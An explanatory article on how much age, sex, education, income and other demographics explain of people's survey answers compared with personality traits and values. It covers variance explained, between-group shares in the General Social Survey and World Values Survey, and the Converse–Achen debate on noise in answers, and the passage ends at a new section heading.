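# How much demographics explain of people's survey answers, compared with personality traits and values

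## Demographics, traits, values and what "variance explained" means

Nearly all opinion surveys record a few background facts about each respondent, and researchers and journalists then report the results by group, comparing women with men, for example, or graduates with everybody else. The practice suggests that background has a good deal to do with opinion. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have used several methods to measure how well age, sex, race, education and income predict a person's answers to questions about politics, morality, money, religion and other people. Some have also compared how well personality traits and personal values predict the same answers.

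### Demographic variables, traits, values and attitudes

Demographic variables are facts about a person's position in society. Almost every list includes age, sex, race, education and income, and many add region, marital status and employment. An outsider could in principle check most of them.

Personality traits are stable tendencies in how a person thinks, feels and acts. Psychologists usually measure the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One common questionnaire is the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2. Respondents rate how far they agree that they are someone who, for example, "is outgoing, sociable" (extraversion) or "tends to be disorganized" (conscientiousness, scored in reverse). These items are reproduced in EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2*, a page in a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego. In this inventory,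 neuroticism is called Negative Emotionality and openness is called Open-Mindedness, according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*.

Personal values are broad goals that a person treats as important across many situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list has ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, define benevolence as care for the people one deals with often, and universalism as concern for all people and for nature. To measure the ten values, researchers show respondents short portraits of other people and ask how similar each one is to them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at ...". The portrait for power begins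 "It is important to him to be rich". Researchers then often subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, because someone who rates every portrait as similar to them has not shown which values matter most to them.

An attitude is a judgement for or against a particular thing, such as a party, policy, institution or group of people, so it is narrower than a value. Most survey answers that researchers try to predict are attitudes.

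Traits and values are themselves answers to survey questions, which age and race mostly are not. A person who says that safety and social order matter a great deal, and later in the same interview favours longer prison sentences, may have given two versions of the same answer. When values predict attitudes better than age does, part of the advantage may come from this similarity in content. Values can also be the outcome that researchers try to explain. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) examines how well age, gender, education, income, country and religion account for Schwartz's ten values.

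### What counts as a demographic variable

Researchers do not agree on where demographics stop. The disagreement matters, because the variables in dispute are often the ones that predict best.

In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) predicted which of the two main presidential candidates respondents to the American National Election Studies had voted for, using surveys from 1952 to 2020. With age, gender, race, education and income, they got 63.9 per cent right on average. A longer list of demographic variables that included religion, church attendance, region, home ownership and marital status raised accuracy to 67.4 per cent. When they added the respondent's party identification to the five basic variables, accuracy generally reached 90 per cent or more from the 1996 election onward. Researchers who count party identification as a demographic variable could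 therefore report that demographics nearly determine the vote.

*The Cultural Divide* (Desmet and Wacziarg, 2018) in a sense groups party with demographics, sorting Americans by eleven "identity cleavages" that include party, religion, region, age, education and income. Desmet and Wacziarg also pointed out that people can pick the party that already matches their beliefs, so a growing gap between Democrats and Republicans may come from people switching parties rather than from parties changing their members' beliefs. Religion is harder to classify, because many people inherit one but can leave it, and how often they attend services is a behaviour. Kim and Zilinsky counted church attendance among the demographic predictors, while Desmet and Wacziarg counted it among the answers to be predicted.

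The same confusion appears in studies that use language models to imitate survey respondents. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) uses eight "demographic dimensions", including religion, country and urban or rural residence, but not party. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) lists party, ideology, interest in politics and whether the person discusses politics with family and friends in a table of "demographic variables", along with race, gender and age. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully separates socio-demographic variables from attitudinal and behavioural ones.

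Pollsters have argued about party for longer, because they adjust their samples to match the population and must decide what to match. Party identification "is an attitude, not a demographic", according to Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation and Election Polls in 2012* (2012). Pew's evidence was that people change their answer. In its *Party Affiliation*, written during the 2004 campaign, 18 per cent of 1,113 voters interviewed in September 2000 and again that November answered the party question differently the second time. Pew and others now weight their surveys by party. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) uses samples matched to census figures for age, race and education and also to targets for party. Pew's change doesn't really show that its old position was wrong. Its stated reason is that willingness to take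 surveys became more closely linked to political views, and a pollster can correct for that link whether party is an attitude or a demographic.

The stricter usage, which excludes party and ideology, seems better for this question. Counting them as demographics would partly mean using political opinions to predict political opinions, which would make demographics appear to explain more than they do.

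### How researchers measure prediction

Suppose a thousand people rate their trust in the courts from 1 to 10. Somebody who must guess each rating, and who knows only the overall average, can do no better than to guess that average every time. The guesses miss, some by a lot. Square each miss, take the average of the squares, and the result is the variance. Now let the guesser learn each person's age group and guess the average of that group. The misses usually shrink a little. Variance explained, written R², is the proportion by which the average squared miss shrinks:

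R² = 1 − (average squared miss with the predictors) ÷ (average squared miss without them)

R² runs from 0, where the predictors don't help, to 1, where every guess is exact. With several predictors, the guesses come from a regression, which finds the weights for age, sex, income and so on that make the total squared error as small as possible. The word "explained" is generous, because R² measures how closely the predictors and the answers are associated and doesn't show whether one causes the other.

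To find out what a single predictor contributes, researchers often compute a partial R². Desmet and Wacziarg regressed each of 76 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on all eleven groupings at once. They then ran the regression again without, say, religion, and took the difference between the two R² values as religion's share. All eleven groupings together, party included, explained between 11.4 and 15.5 per cent of the variance, depending on the year. The separate shares do not add up to that total. Education and income tend to go together, so when one drops out of the regression the other takes over some of its work, and the part they have in common shows up in neither share. (Many statisticians use "partial R²" for something slightly different, the same difference divided by the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained.)

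The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. With one predictor, R² is r squared. With several, researchers sometimes report the "multiple correlation", which is the square root of R². A correlation that looks fairly large can therefore mean that the predictors explain only a small share of the variance. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a median multiple correlation of 0.210 across 42 questions in the European Social Survey, with age, gender, education, income and left-right position as predictors. Squaring it gives about 4 per cent of the variance. The highest was 0.47, or 22 per cent, for a question about how people feel about their household income, which was one of the predictors.

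Some psychologists think researchers should not square r. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, call the habit "actively misleading" and borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's correlation with the winnings is 0.447 and the dime's is 0.894, which matches the one-to-two ratio of the coins' values. Squaring gives 20 and 80 per cent, as if the dime mattered four times as much. They are right about the coins, and right that writers often square a correlation to belittle it. But the objection has less force when the aim is to predict a person's answer, because what matters then is how much the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) shrinks. A correlation of 0.30 shrinks it by less than 5 per cent, so the squared figure of 9 per cent, if anything, overstates how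 much the predictor helps.

R² and r can also mislead because a regression fits accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. Adding predictors never lowers R² in the data used to fit the model, even when the predictors are pure noise. Out-of-sample prediction addresses this by testing the model on people who weren't used to fit it. Kim and Zilinsky, for example, built their models on 80 per cent of each year's respondents and tested them on the remaining 20 per cent. For yes/no outcomes, the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of correct guesses, which needs to be compared with a baseline. If one candidate takes 60 per cent of the vote, guessing that everyone voted for the winner is right 60 per cent of the time, without any information about individual voters.

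### A worked example

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B answer yes to a question. A newspaper would report a ten-point gap.

If we score yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is the share of yeses times the share of noes. Overall, 55 per cent say yes, so the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. The group label therefore explains 0.0025 / 0.2475, or 1.0 per cent, of the variance. The other 99 per cent is variation among people in the same group.

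Without the group label, the best guess is yes for everyone, which is right 55 per cent of the time. With the label, the best guess for group A is still yes, which is right 60 per cent of the time. For group B, either answer is right half the time. The average of 60 and 50 is 55, so the label does not improve the guesses.

The label improves accuracy only when it changes the most likely answer for some people. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other had said yes, the label would have explained 4 per cent of the variance and raised accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent and 60 per cent had said yes, it would have explained 12 per cent of the variance but added nothing to accuracy, because yes would still have been the best guess for everyone. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore leaves out information.

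Many answers come on a scale and not as yes or no. For these, researchers often express the gap between two groups as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation inside the groups (the typical distance of a person from the group's own average). For two groups of equal size, d converts into variance explained:

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

The formula follows from the same reasoning as before. Measured in standard deviations, each group's average lies d/2 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is d²/4, while the variance inside them is 1. The share between groups is therefore d²/4 divided by (1 + d²/4), which simplifies to d²/(d² + 4). Researchers conventionally follow the statistician Jacob Cohen in calling differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large.

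| Difference in means (d) | Usual label | Correlation (r) | Variance explained (R²) | Reduction in the typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 0.10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | medium | 0.24 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.8 | large | 0.37 | 14% | 7% |

The gap between 60 and 50 per cent is a d of about 0.2. Cohen's labels for effect sizes deserve little weight. A "medium" effect explains 6 per cent of the variance on his scale for d but 9 per cent on his scale for correlations, where 0.30 is medium and 0.50 large. Funder and Ozer report that he later told friends he regretted suggesting the labels.

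### Why a certain gap can be a poor guide to one person

If a survey reached 1,000 people in each of the groups at 60 and 50 per cent, the gap between them would almost certainly be real. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 surveys if the two groups thought alike. The gap also matters for totals. If group A grows from half of the electorate to 60 per cent, overall support rises by one point, which can decide a close vote. A pollster who interviews too many people from group A will get the total wrong by a similar amount.

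A bigger survey would make the 60 and the 50 more exact, but the best guess about a single respondent would still be right 55 per cent of the time, because people would vary around those averages as much as before. Hanel and colleagues give a real example. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, in samples of 911 and 2,202 people, and the difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. It was a "medium" difference (d = 0.51), which would explain about 6 per cent of the variance in two groups of equal size, and most Americans had chosen answers that were also common among Yemenis. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, found the same pattern in 76 countries, where ethnicity was a significant predictor of people's values but values varied more within ethnic groups than between them.

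Factors that explain little variance sometimes matter a great deal. In a trial described in *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11 per cent of the variance in who had one. Heart attacks were rare with or without the drug, so knowing who took aspirin hardly helps to predict who will have one, but across a whole population the drug would prevent a great many. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson calculated that differences in skill between major-league batters explain about a third of one per cent of the variance in whether a single turn at bat produces a hit. When he asked psychologists at Yale to estimate the figure, their median answer was 25 per cent. Even the difference between a very good batter, who gets 320 hits in 1,000 attempts, and a poor one, who gets 220,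 explains only 1.3 per cent. Over a season, the better batter's advantage adds up and wins games.

Abelson's argument supports taking small effects seriously when they add up, as they can over a season, across an electorate, or in a series of decisions that all lean the same way. He did not extend it to cases where nothing accumulates, such as guessing one person's answer to one question. Some of that answer is also noise, since people do not always give the same answer when asked twice.

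The same difference between totals and individuals appears when language models predict survey answers. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used models to estimate answers to a large American health and nutrition survey. After calibration against some real answers, the estimates for the whole population were unbiased, but individuals' answers remained hard to predict. A model given only a demographic profile cannot distinguish between two people who share it, even if their diets differ.

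## Large surveys: differences between groups and within them

The gap between 60 and 50 per cent involved one question and two groups. To find out how far a whole society divides along group lines, researchers have to repeat that calculation for dozens of questions, many with more than two possible answers, and for many ways of grouping people. Some economists use an index from population genetics, the fixation index or FST. It gives the between-group share, which is the part of all variation in answers that lies between groups rather than within them.

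### How to calculate the between-group share

Begin with the chance that two random people give different answers to a question. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the shares of the population that choose each answer. Two people both choose the first answer with probability s₁², the second with probability s₂², and so on, so the chance that they disagree is

H = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + …)

H is the total heterogeneity. The next step is to work out the same chance inside each group and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. The between-group share is then

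FST = 1 − (average H inside the groups ÷ total H)

This measure is 0 when answers within every group vary as much as they do in the whole population, and 1 when everyone within a group agrees and only the groups differ.

In the example, 55 per cent of everyone says yes and 45 per cent says no, so total heterogeneity is 1 − (0.3025 + 0.2025) = 0.495. This means that two people picked at random from the whole population disagree 49.5 per cent of the time. Heterogeneity is 0.480 in group A, where 60 per cent say yes, and 0.500 in group B, where 50 per cent do. The average is 0.490, so two people picked at random from the same group disagree 49.0 per cent of the time. The between-group share is 1 − 0.490/0.495, or 1.0 per cent.

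The answer matches the R² for the same example, as it always does for yes/no questions, because H is then exactly twice the variance. With three or more answers, the two measures can differ. Suppose 40 per cent of group A have a great deal of confidence in the courts, 40 per cent have some and 20 per cent have hardly any, while group B splits 30, 40 and 30. FST is 0.8 per cent, but if the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, R² is 1.7 per cent. FST is lower because it treats every pair of different answers as equally far apart, so it doesn't reflect group B's shift in one direction along the scale. However, FST can detect a difference that R² can't, when one group clusters in the middle and the other splits between the extremes with the same average.

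### Eleven groupings of Americans

Desmet and Wacziarg applied the index to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2016. They used 76 regularly asked questions about values and attitudes, on subjects from gun permits and abortion to confidence in Congress and whether life is exciting or dull. Twenty-six are yes/no questions and 50 use a scale. On average, two random Americans gave different answers 49 per cent of the time, and this rate hardly changed in four decades. The table shows the share of this disagreement that is between groups, averaged over the 76 questions.

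| Grouping | Average, 1972–2016 | 1972–73 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 2.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Religion | 2.1% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Age | 1.8% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Family income | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Work status | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Ethnic origin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Region | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Party | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Race | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Size of town | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
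| Sex | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Even for education, the strongest grouping on average, people in the same group disagree almost as often as people chosen at random. Two random Americans disagree about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 48 per cent for two with the same level of education.

Some subjects divide groups more than others. Desmet and Wacziarg pooled 13,376 figures, one for each combination of question, grouping and period, and compared types of question with the least divisive type, marital happiness. The between-group share was 2.9 points higher for questions about religious affiliation and behaviour, 2.5 points higher for free speech and 1.4 points higher for sex. It was only 0.1 points higher for confidence in institutions, so knowing somebody's background is almost no help in predicting whether they trust Congress or the press.

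The religious result is partly circular, because the two questions in that category ask how often people attend services and how fundamentalist they are, and one of the eleven groupings is religion itself, including "none". A few other questions have the same problem. Income is a grouping, and the 76 questions include what social class people think they belong to and how they think their family's income compares with other families'. The averages in the table would probably be a little lower if they covered only opinions.

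Free speech is a better example of a real group difference, and it also shows that one can disappear. In 1972, 80 per cent of people in cities of more than a million would have let an atheist speak against religion in their community, compared with 58 per cent in places of fewer than 10,000. If the two groups were equal in size, that 22-point gap would give a between-group share of 5.7 per cent. By 2016 the figures were 80 and 78 per cent, and the share was close to zero. The gap in opinion on homosexuality, by contrast, doubled between 1990 and 2016. In 1990, 83 per cent of people in the small places and 78 per cent in the big cities thought homosexual relations were always wrong. By 2016 the figures were 45 and 35 per cent.

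### All eleven groupings together

A person belongs to all of these groups at once, so what they explain together matters more than any single row. In Desmet and Wacziarg's regressions, all eleven together explained 15.5 per cent of the variance in 1972–73, 11.4 per cent in 1996–98 and 15.1 per cent in 2016.

Party added 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0 points in the three periods, so the joint figures without it are 14.5, 10.4 and 13.1 per cent. Race alone had a between-group share of 1.1 per cent but added only 0.2 points on average, because the ethnic origin variable has a category for sub-Saharan Africa and already contains most of the information about who is black.

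Some of the remaining figure is due to chance, because Desmet and Wacziarg fitted and scored each regression on the same people. The groupings have 62 categories, or 51 predictors after leaving out one reference category per grouping. Even if these predictors had no connection to the answers, they would account for about 1.7 per cent of the variance among 3,000 respondents and 3.4 per cent among 1,500. The 2016 figure also comes from a single wave of the survey, while nearly all the others pool two, so part of the apparent jump after 2014 may come from the smaller sample. In the appendix, Desmet and Wacziarg pooled five years at a time and added 20 more questions. The joint figure then ranged from 11.2 per cent in the mid-1990s to 14.0 per cent in 2007–11, and was 13.2 per cent in 2012–16. Excluding party and allowing for chance, demographics probably explain around a tenth of the variance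 in the American data.

That is still higher than the median of about 4 per cent for the European Social Survey. But the American regressions had many more predictors, some of the questions were closely related to the groupings, and an average is more sensitive than a median to a few very predictable questions. Desmet and Wacziarg's regressions can also understate how much the groupings explain, because they add up the groupings' effects without allowing for combinations, such as black women differing from white men by more than race and sex would separately suggest. Desmet and Wacziarg mention this as something still to test.

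Desmet and Wacziarg's 2021 journal version extends the data to 2018. They report that divides by religion and political orientation had grown, those by income and race had followed a mild U-shape, and those by sex and town size were flat or falling. Some of the growth in political divides may come from people switching to a party that suits them. People can't change their race or age in this way.

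Later work by Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg is consistent with this. UCLA Anderson Review's *Cultural Polarization Isn't New — But Its Alignment With Political Divisions Is* reports their finding that Americans' deep divisions on moral, religious and social values have been fairly steady for 40 years but now line up with politics. If that is right, party has become a better predictor of people's values without the country becoming more divided over them.

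### Ethnic groups in 76 countries

The United States could be unusual. Desmet and colleagues tested the common assumption that ethnicity largely determines what people believe in countries with deep ethnic divisions. They used 941 questions about norms, values and preferences from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, about 294 of which were asked in the average country. The definition of an ethnic group varied by country. In Zambia, where nearly every respondent is black, they grouped people by which of 18 languages they speak at home. In Venezuela, where nearly every respondent speaks Spanish, they used the ethnic group people reported.

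In separate regressions for each question in each country, ethnicity helped to predict the answers to 43 per cent of the questions, even with age, sex, education and income included. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The proportion was 67 per cent in South Asia and 62 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, but 31 per cent in Western Europe and 17 per cent in Latin America.

But differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in answers. With around 1,500 respondents per question, even differences that small are often statistically significant. Values were also no more varied in countries with many ethnic groups than in countries with few, which suggests that ethnic diversity and diversity of values are not the same thing.

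To check whether the World Values Survey asks only about things on which everybody varies in the same way, Desmet and colleagues grouped people by country instead of ethnicity. The between-group share was then about five times larger, so the questions can pick up group differences where they exist.

### How much the answers of two groups overlap

Hanel and colleagues measured how similar groups are, using World Values Survey data from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared groups on Schwartz's ten values and twelve other variables, including trust in strangers, trust in science, attitudes to democracy and moral views on subjects from stealing to homosexuality.

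Their main measure is the percentage of common responses. Draw the two groups' answers as two bell curves of the same width, one laid over the other, and the measure is the percentage of the area that the curves share. It depends only on d:

Common responses = 2 × Φ(−d/2) × 100

Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When d is 0, the curves coincide and the overlap is 100 per cent. A small difference (d = 0.2) gives an overlap of 92 per cent, a medium one (0.5) gives 80 and a large one (0.8) gives 69. Real answers don't follow bell curves exactly, so Hanel and colleagues also counted the overlap directly from the answers. The two results differed by 2 per cent on average.

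The researchers point out a weakness in this measure. If everybody in both groups gives nearly the same answer, a trivial difference can produce a large d and a low overlap. They therefore added an "absolute effect", which is the gap between the two medians as a percentage of the largest possible gap on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, a gap of half a point is an absolute effect of 10 per cent.

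They then compared every pair of groups within each grouping, such as the 1,770 pairs of countries and the 45 pairs of age groups. The third column of the table shows the variance that the group label would explain for two groups of equal size. These figures are approximate because they are converted from the average overlap.

| Grouping | Average common responses | Approximate variance explained | Least similar pair |
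|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | 4% | Pakistan against the Netherlands and Sweden, on sexual and personal morality: 6% |
| Religious denomination | 91% | 1% | Evangelicals and Hindus, on violence: 66% |
| Income | 96% | 0.3% | Second-lowest and highest groups, on left-right position: 79% |
| Education | 96% | 0.3% | Lowest and highest levels, on sexual and personal morality: 74% |
| Age | 96% | 0.3% | Born by 1946 and born after 1990, on the value of stimulation: 65% |
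| Sex | 97% | 0.1% | Men and women, on the value of stimulation: 90% |

Differences between countries are the largest in the table. The widest gap is on sexual and personal morality, where the median score on a scale from 1 to 10 was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands and Sweden. Differences between religions come second, but some of these probably reflect differences between countries. Most of the world's Hindus live in India, so comparing Hindus with Evangelicals largely means comparing India with other places.

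The medium-sized gap in trust in science between Yemenis and Americans corresponds to 80 per cent of responses in common. India and Libya were the furthest apart of all the countries, with only 42 per cent in common. The median score was 6.33 out of 10 in India and 9.67 in Libya, and all 60 countries were above the midpoint. India and Libya therefore differ greatly, but both trust science.

Hanel and colleagues conclude that similarities are larger than differences nearly everywhere. They count two groups as more different than similar only when the groups share less than 50 per cent of responses and the absolute effect is above 50 per cent. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries. But this rule makes it very easy to classify groups as similar. An overlap of 50 per cent corresponds to a d of 1.35, a difference large enough to explain 31 per cent of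 the variance, far more than almost anything in survey research explains. The averages in the table are better evidence than the count of 274, but they still overstate similarity for some groupings, because most pairs of age or income groups are close together, and people in adjacent income bands have little reason to disagree.

The same difference between groups also looks bigger in a bar chart than in overlapping curves. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people charts of two simulated groups and asked how similar the groups were, from 0 to 100. For a gap of d = 0.5, people who saw overlapping curves gave an average of 78, and people who saw ordinary bar charts gave 65. They count the bar-chart ratings as less accurate because the true overlap is 80 per cent. But participants were asked to rate similarity, not to estimate overlap, so it isn't clear that 65 was a mistake.

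### Are values demographics under another name?

If people's values were a product of their age, sex and education, a value score would be an indirect measure of their background, and later comparisons in which values predict attitudes better than demographics do would mean little.

Sargisson, De Groot and Steg (2020), in *The Relationship Between Sociodemographics and Environmental Values Across Seven European Countries*, tested how well personal characteristics predict values among 11,820 people in France, Greece, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Participants rated 13 values as guiding principles in their lives: four altruistic, such as equality and social justice; four biospheric, such as preventing pollution; and five egoistic, such as wealth and authority. The predictors were gender, age, education, income, how urban a person's home is, and left-right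 political orientation.

| Type of value | All seven countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 5% | Greece, 3% | Norway, 10% |
| Biospheric | 3% | Greece, 1% | Norway, 9% |
| Egoistic | 3% | Hungary, 1% | Switzerland, 9% |

Education, income and urban living contributed almost nothing. Women and older people scored a little higher on altruistic and biospheric values, and right-wing people scored higher on egoistic ones. Nearly all these relationships were statistically significant, as expected in a sample of almost 12,000 people.

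The figures are even smaller without political orientation, which was by far the strongest of the six predictors of egoistic values, with a standardised weight of 0.14. Because left-right position is only weakly related to the other five predictors, it adds roughly the square of its weight to R², or about 2 percentage points. Age, gender, education, income and urban living may therefore explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in how egoistic people's values are.

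Unreliable measurement can't rescue the demographic account. Answers to any short set of questions contain some noise, which no predictor can explain, and the reliability of the three value scales was between 0.75 and 0.89. Dividing the R² by the reliability gives a rough idea of what a noiseless scale would show, and it raises 5 per cent to about 7 and 3 per cent to less than 4. (How much of a single answer is noise is a question for surveys that interview the same people twice.)

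Other evidence on particular demographic variables is consistent with this. Schwartz and Rubel's comparison of men and women across 127 cultural groups is the standard work on sex differences in values. As Sargisson and colleagues report it, women gave more importance to concern for others (d of 0.21 to 0.29) and men to their own success and power (0.20 to 0.32). These differences appear across the world, but even for the largest, a d of 0.32, sex explains only 2.5 per cent of the variance.

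Age is a stronger predictor of stimulation, the value that covers excitement and adventure. In Hanel's data, the responses of people born by 1946 and people born after 1990 overlapped by 65 per cent, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations (d). If the taste for excitement declines evenly across the ten age groups, age would explain about 8 per cent of the variance in it. The survey can't separate the effect of growing old from that of being born in a certain decade, but this makes no difference for prediction.

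Country divides people's attitudes more than any other demographic variable, but it is a weak guide to how they rank their values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three different measures of values, in samples from 67, 19 and 62 countries, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high nearly everywhere. Only conformity values seemed to be shared within countries and to differ between them. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two other explanations, that people judge themselves against their own compatriots and that nationalities use rating scales differently.

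Demographics predict values slightly, and some values more strongly. But if age, sex, education, income and even politics leave 90 per cent or more of the variation in values unexplained, values can add a good deal of information to a demographic profile.

### Tails, minorities and totals

A critic can accept these numbers and still think that overlap and variance are the wrong things to measure. Two groups can overlap almost completely in the middle and differ a lot at the extremes, which are sometimes what matters, for example when the subject is support for political violence or willingness to spend every weekend campaigning.

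The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose opinions in two groups of equal size follow bell curves with the same spread, and take a threshold two or three standard deviations above the lower group's average.

| Difference (d) | Common responses | Members of the higher group past the threshold for each one from the lower group: 2 SD | Same, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
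| 0.8 | 69% | 5.1 | 10.3 |

With a medium difference, three-quarters of the people past the two-SD threshold come from the higher group, so group membership matters when studying extremists. It is still a poor reason to guess that any one member holds an extreme opinion, because 93 per cent of the higher group are not past the threshold. The calculation also depends heavily on opinion following a bell curve, and survey scales with four or six answers give very little information about how opinion is distributed at the far ends.

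The between-group share also understates how far small groups differ from everyone else. In the 2016 General Social Survey, 38 per cent of black respondents and 16 per cent of white respondents thought the courts were too harsh on criminals. If the two groups were the same size, the between-group share would be 6.1 per cent. If black people were 15 per cent of the sample, the same 22-point gap would give a share of 4.0 per cent, because most of the variation would be among white respondents. Race can therefore have a low share in a national survey even when there is a wide gap on a subject that matters a great deal to the minority.

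Small differences also add up across questions. If men and women differ by d = 0.2 on each of 25 otherwise unrelated questions, you can guess a person's sex correctly 54 per cent of the time from one answer and 69 per cent of the time from a score that combines all 25. A whole questionnaire can therefore be a fairly good guide to someone's group even when no single question is. But this doesn't make the answers easier to predict from a person's sex, which still explains only 1 per cent of the variance in each one.

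The most serious version of the objection is that small differences between groups can matter for whole societies. Desmet and colleagues found that ethnic diversity by itself was only weakly related to civil conflict. Diversity of values was also weakly related to it and, if anything, went with peace. Conflict was more likely where ethnicity explained a high share of the variation in values, although "high" here still means a few per cent. In ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Desmet and Wacziarg add that such countries also provide fewer public goods and have lower incomes, and they warn readers not to assume that small divides are unimportant. The direction of causation is unclear, since a war between ethnic groups is also likely to push their values apart.

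## Repeated surveys: how much of an answer is stable enough to predict

Demographics explain about a tenth of the variance in Americans' answers. Some of the rest comes from lasting differences between people that age, income and the other demographic variables miss. Some is noise, meaning that the same person would have answered differently on another day, and no predictor can explain it. A low R² by itself therefore doesn't show that the predictors are weak. To find out how much of the variance is stable enough to predict, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions again.

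Suppose each answer is the sum of a stable part, which is the same at both interviews, and noise, which is new each time. The two answers then have only the stable part in common, so the correlation between them equals the stable share of the variance. If the correlation is 0.6, 60 per cent of the variance is stable, and no predictor can reach an R² above 0.6, a limit called the retest ceiling.

If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.6, a predictor that matched the stable part of their answers exactly would reach an R² of 0.6. Squaring the correlation gives 0.36, which is the R² for predicting the second answer from the first. That figure is lower because the first answer contains noise of its own.

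### Converse and Achen

Political scientists have argued about the noise in survey answers since 1964, when Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy.

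The answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 about as well as the answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. Converse concluded that the public consists mostly of two groups, people with fixed opinions and people who in effect toss a coin each time. On that assumption, if 13 in 20 people repeat their answer, about 30 per cent have a real opinion. All of them repeat their answer, and half of the other 70 per cent repeat theirs by chance, which makes 65 per cent.

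The theory could be tested because it implied that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was a coin-tosser, whose second and third answers should be unrelated. Answers to a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business fit this prediction almost perfectly. The fit was somewhat worse for the other questions, which Converse attributed to a few people really changing their minds. Converse also pointed out that if a belief is unstable, there is a limit to how closely it can be related to anything else, even to something perfectly stable. If 70 per cent of people are coin-tossers and the two sides are equal in size, the correlation between interviews is 0.30, so an ideal predictor would explain only 30 per cent of the variance in answers.

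Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's data. Questions and answer categories are vague, so a person with a steady opinion can choose different answers on different days. Achen estimated and corrected for this measurement error, and found that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers.

If Converse was right, the error should be concentrated among people who know or care little about politics. Achen tried to predict the size of each respondent's error from the respondent's characteristics, but could hardly do so. He acknowledged that his measure of each person's error was rough, which would make any relationship look weaker, but the multiple correlations were so low that even a large upward correction would not have changed his conclusion. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute, reports that Achen and another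 critic, Robert Erikson, found no link between the consistency of people's answers and their education, social status, or political interest, activity or knowledge. Smith analyzed the same interviews and also found no link.

This result counts against Converse less than it seems to. Converse thought that people have real opinions on a few issues each. Someone may care a great deal about race relations and not at all about foreign aid, so general interest in politics would be a poor guide to whether a person has an opinion on a particular issue. Smith cites telephone surveys in which people who thought an issue more important gave more consistent answers about it, while education had an irregular effect. He also found that switchers on the power and housing question behaved much as Converse would expect. The average association between that answer and four others on domestic policy, on a scale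 with a maximum of 1, was between 0.41 and 0.45 among people who kept to one side and between 0.09 and 0.13 among switchers.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that people's answers change because most people hold conflicting ideas about most issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. Someone who thinks the rich are undeserving, but is also angry at welfare cheats, may support a guaranteed income one month and oppose it the next without being ignorant or misunderstanding the question. In an example they give from 1980, about half of respondents gave the same answer six months apart, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. They estimated that measurement error accounts for half or more of the variance in answers to a typical attitude question.

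All three accounts imply a lot of noise that demographics cannot predict, but they differ on whether anyone can reduce it. If Achen is right, clearer questions would make more of the variation in answers predictable, whereas Converse's account implies that they would help only with people who have an opinion to report.

### The same people, four weeks later

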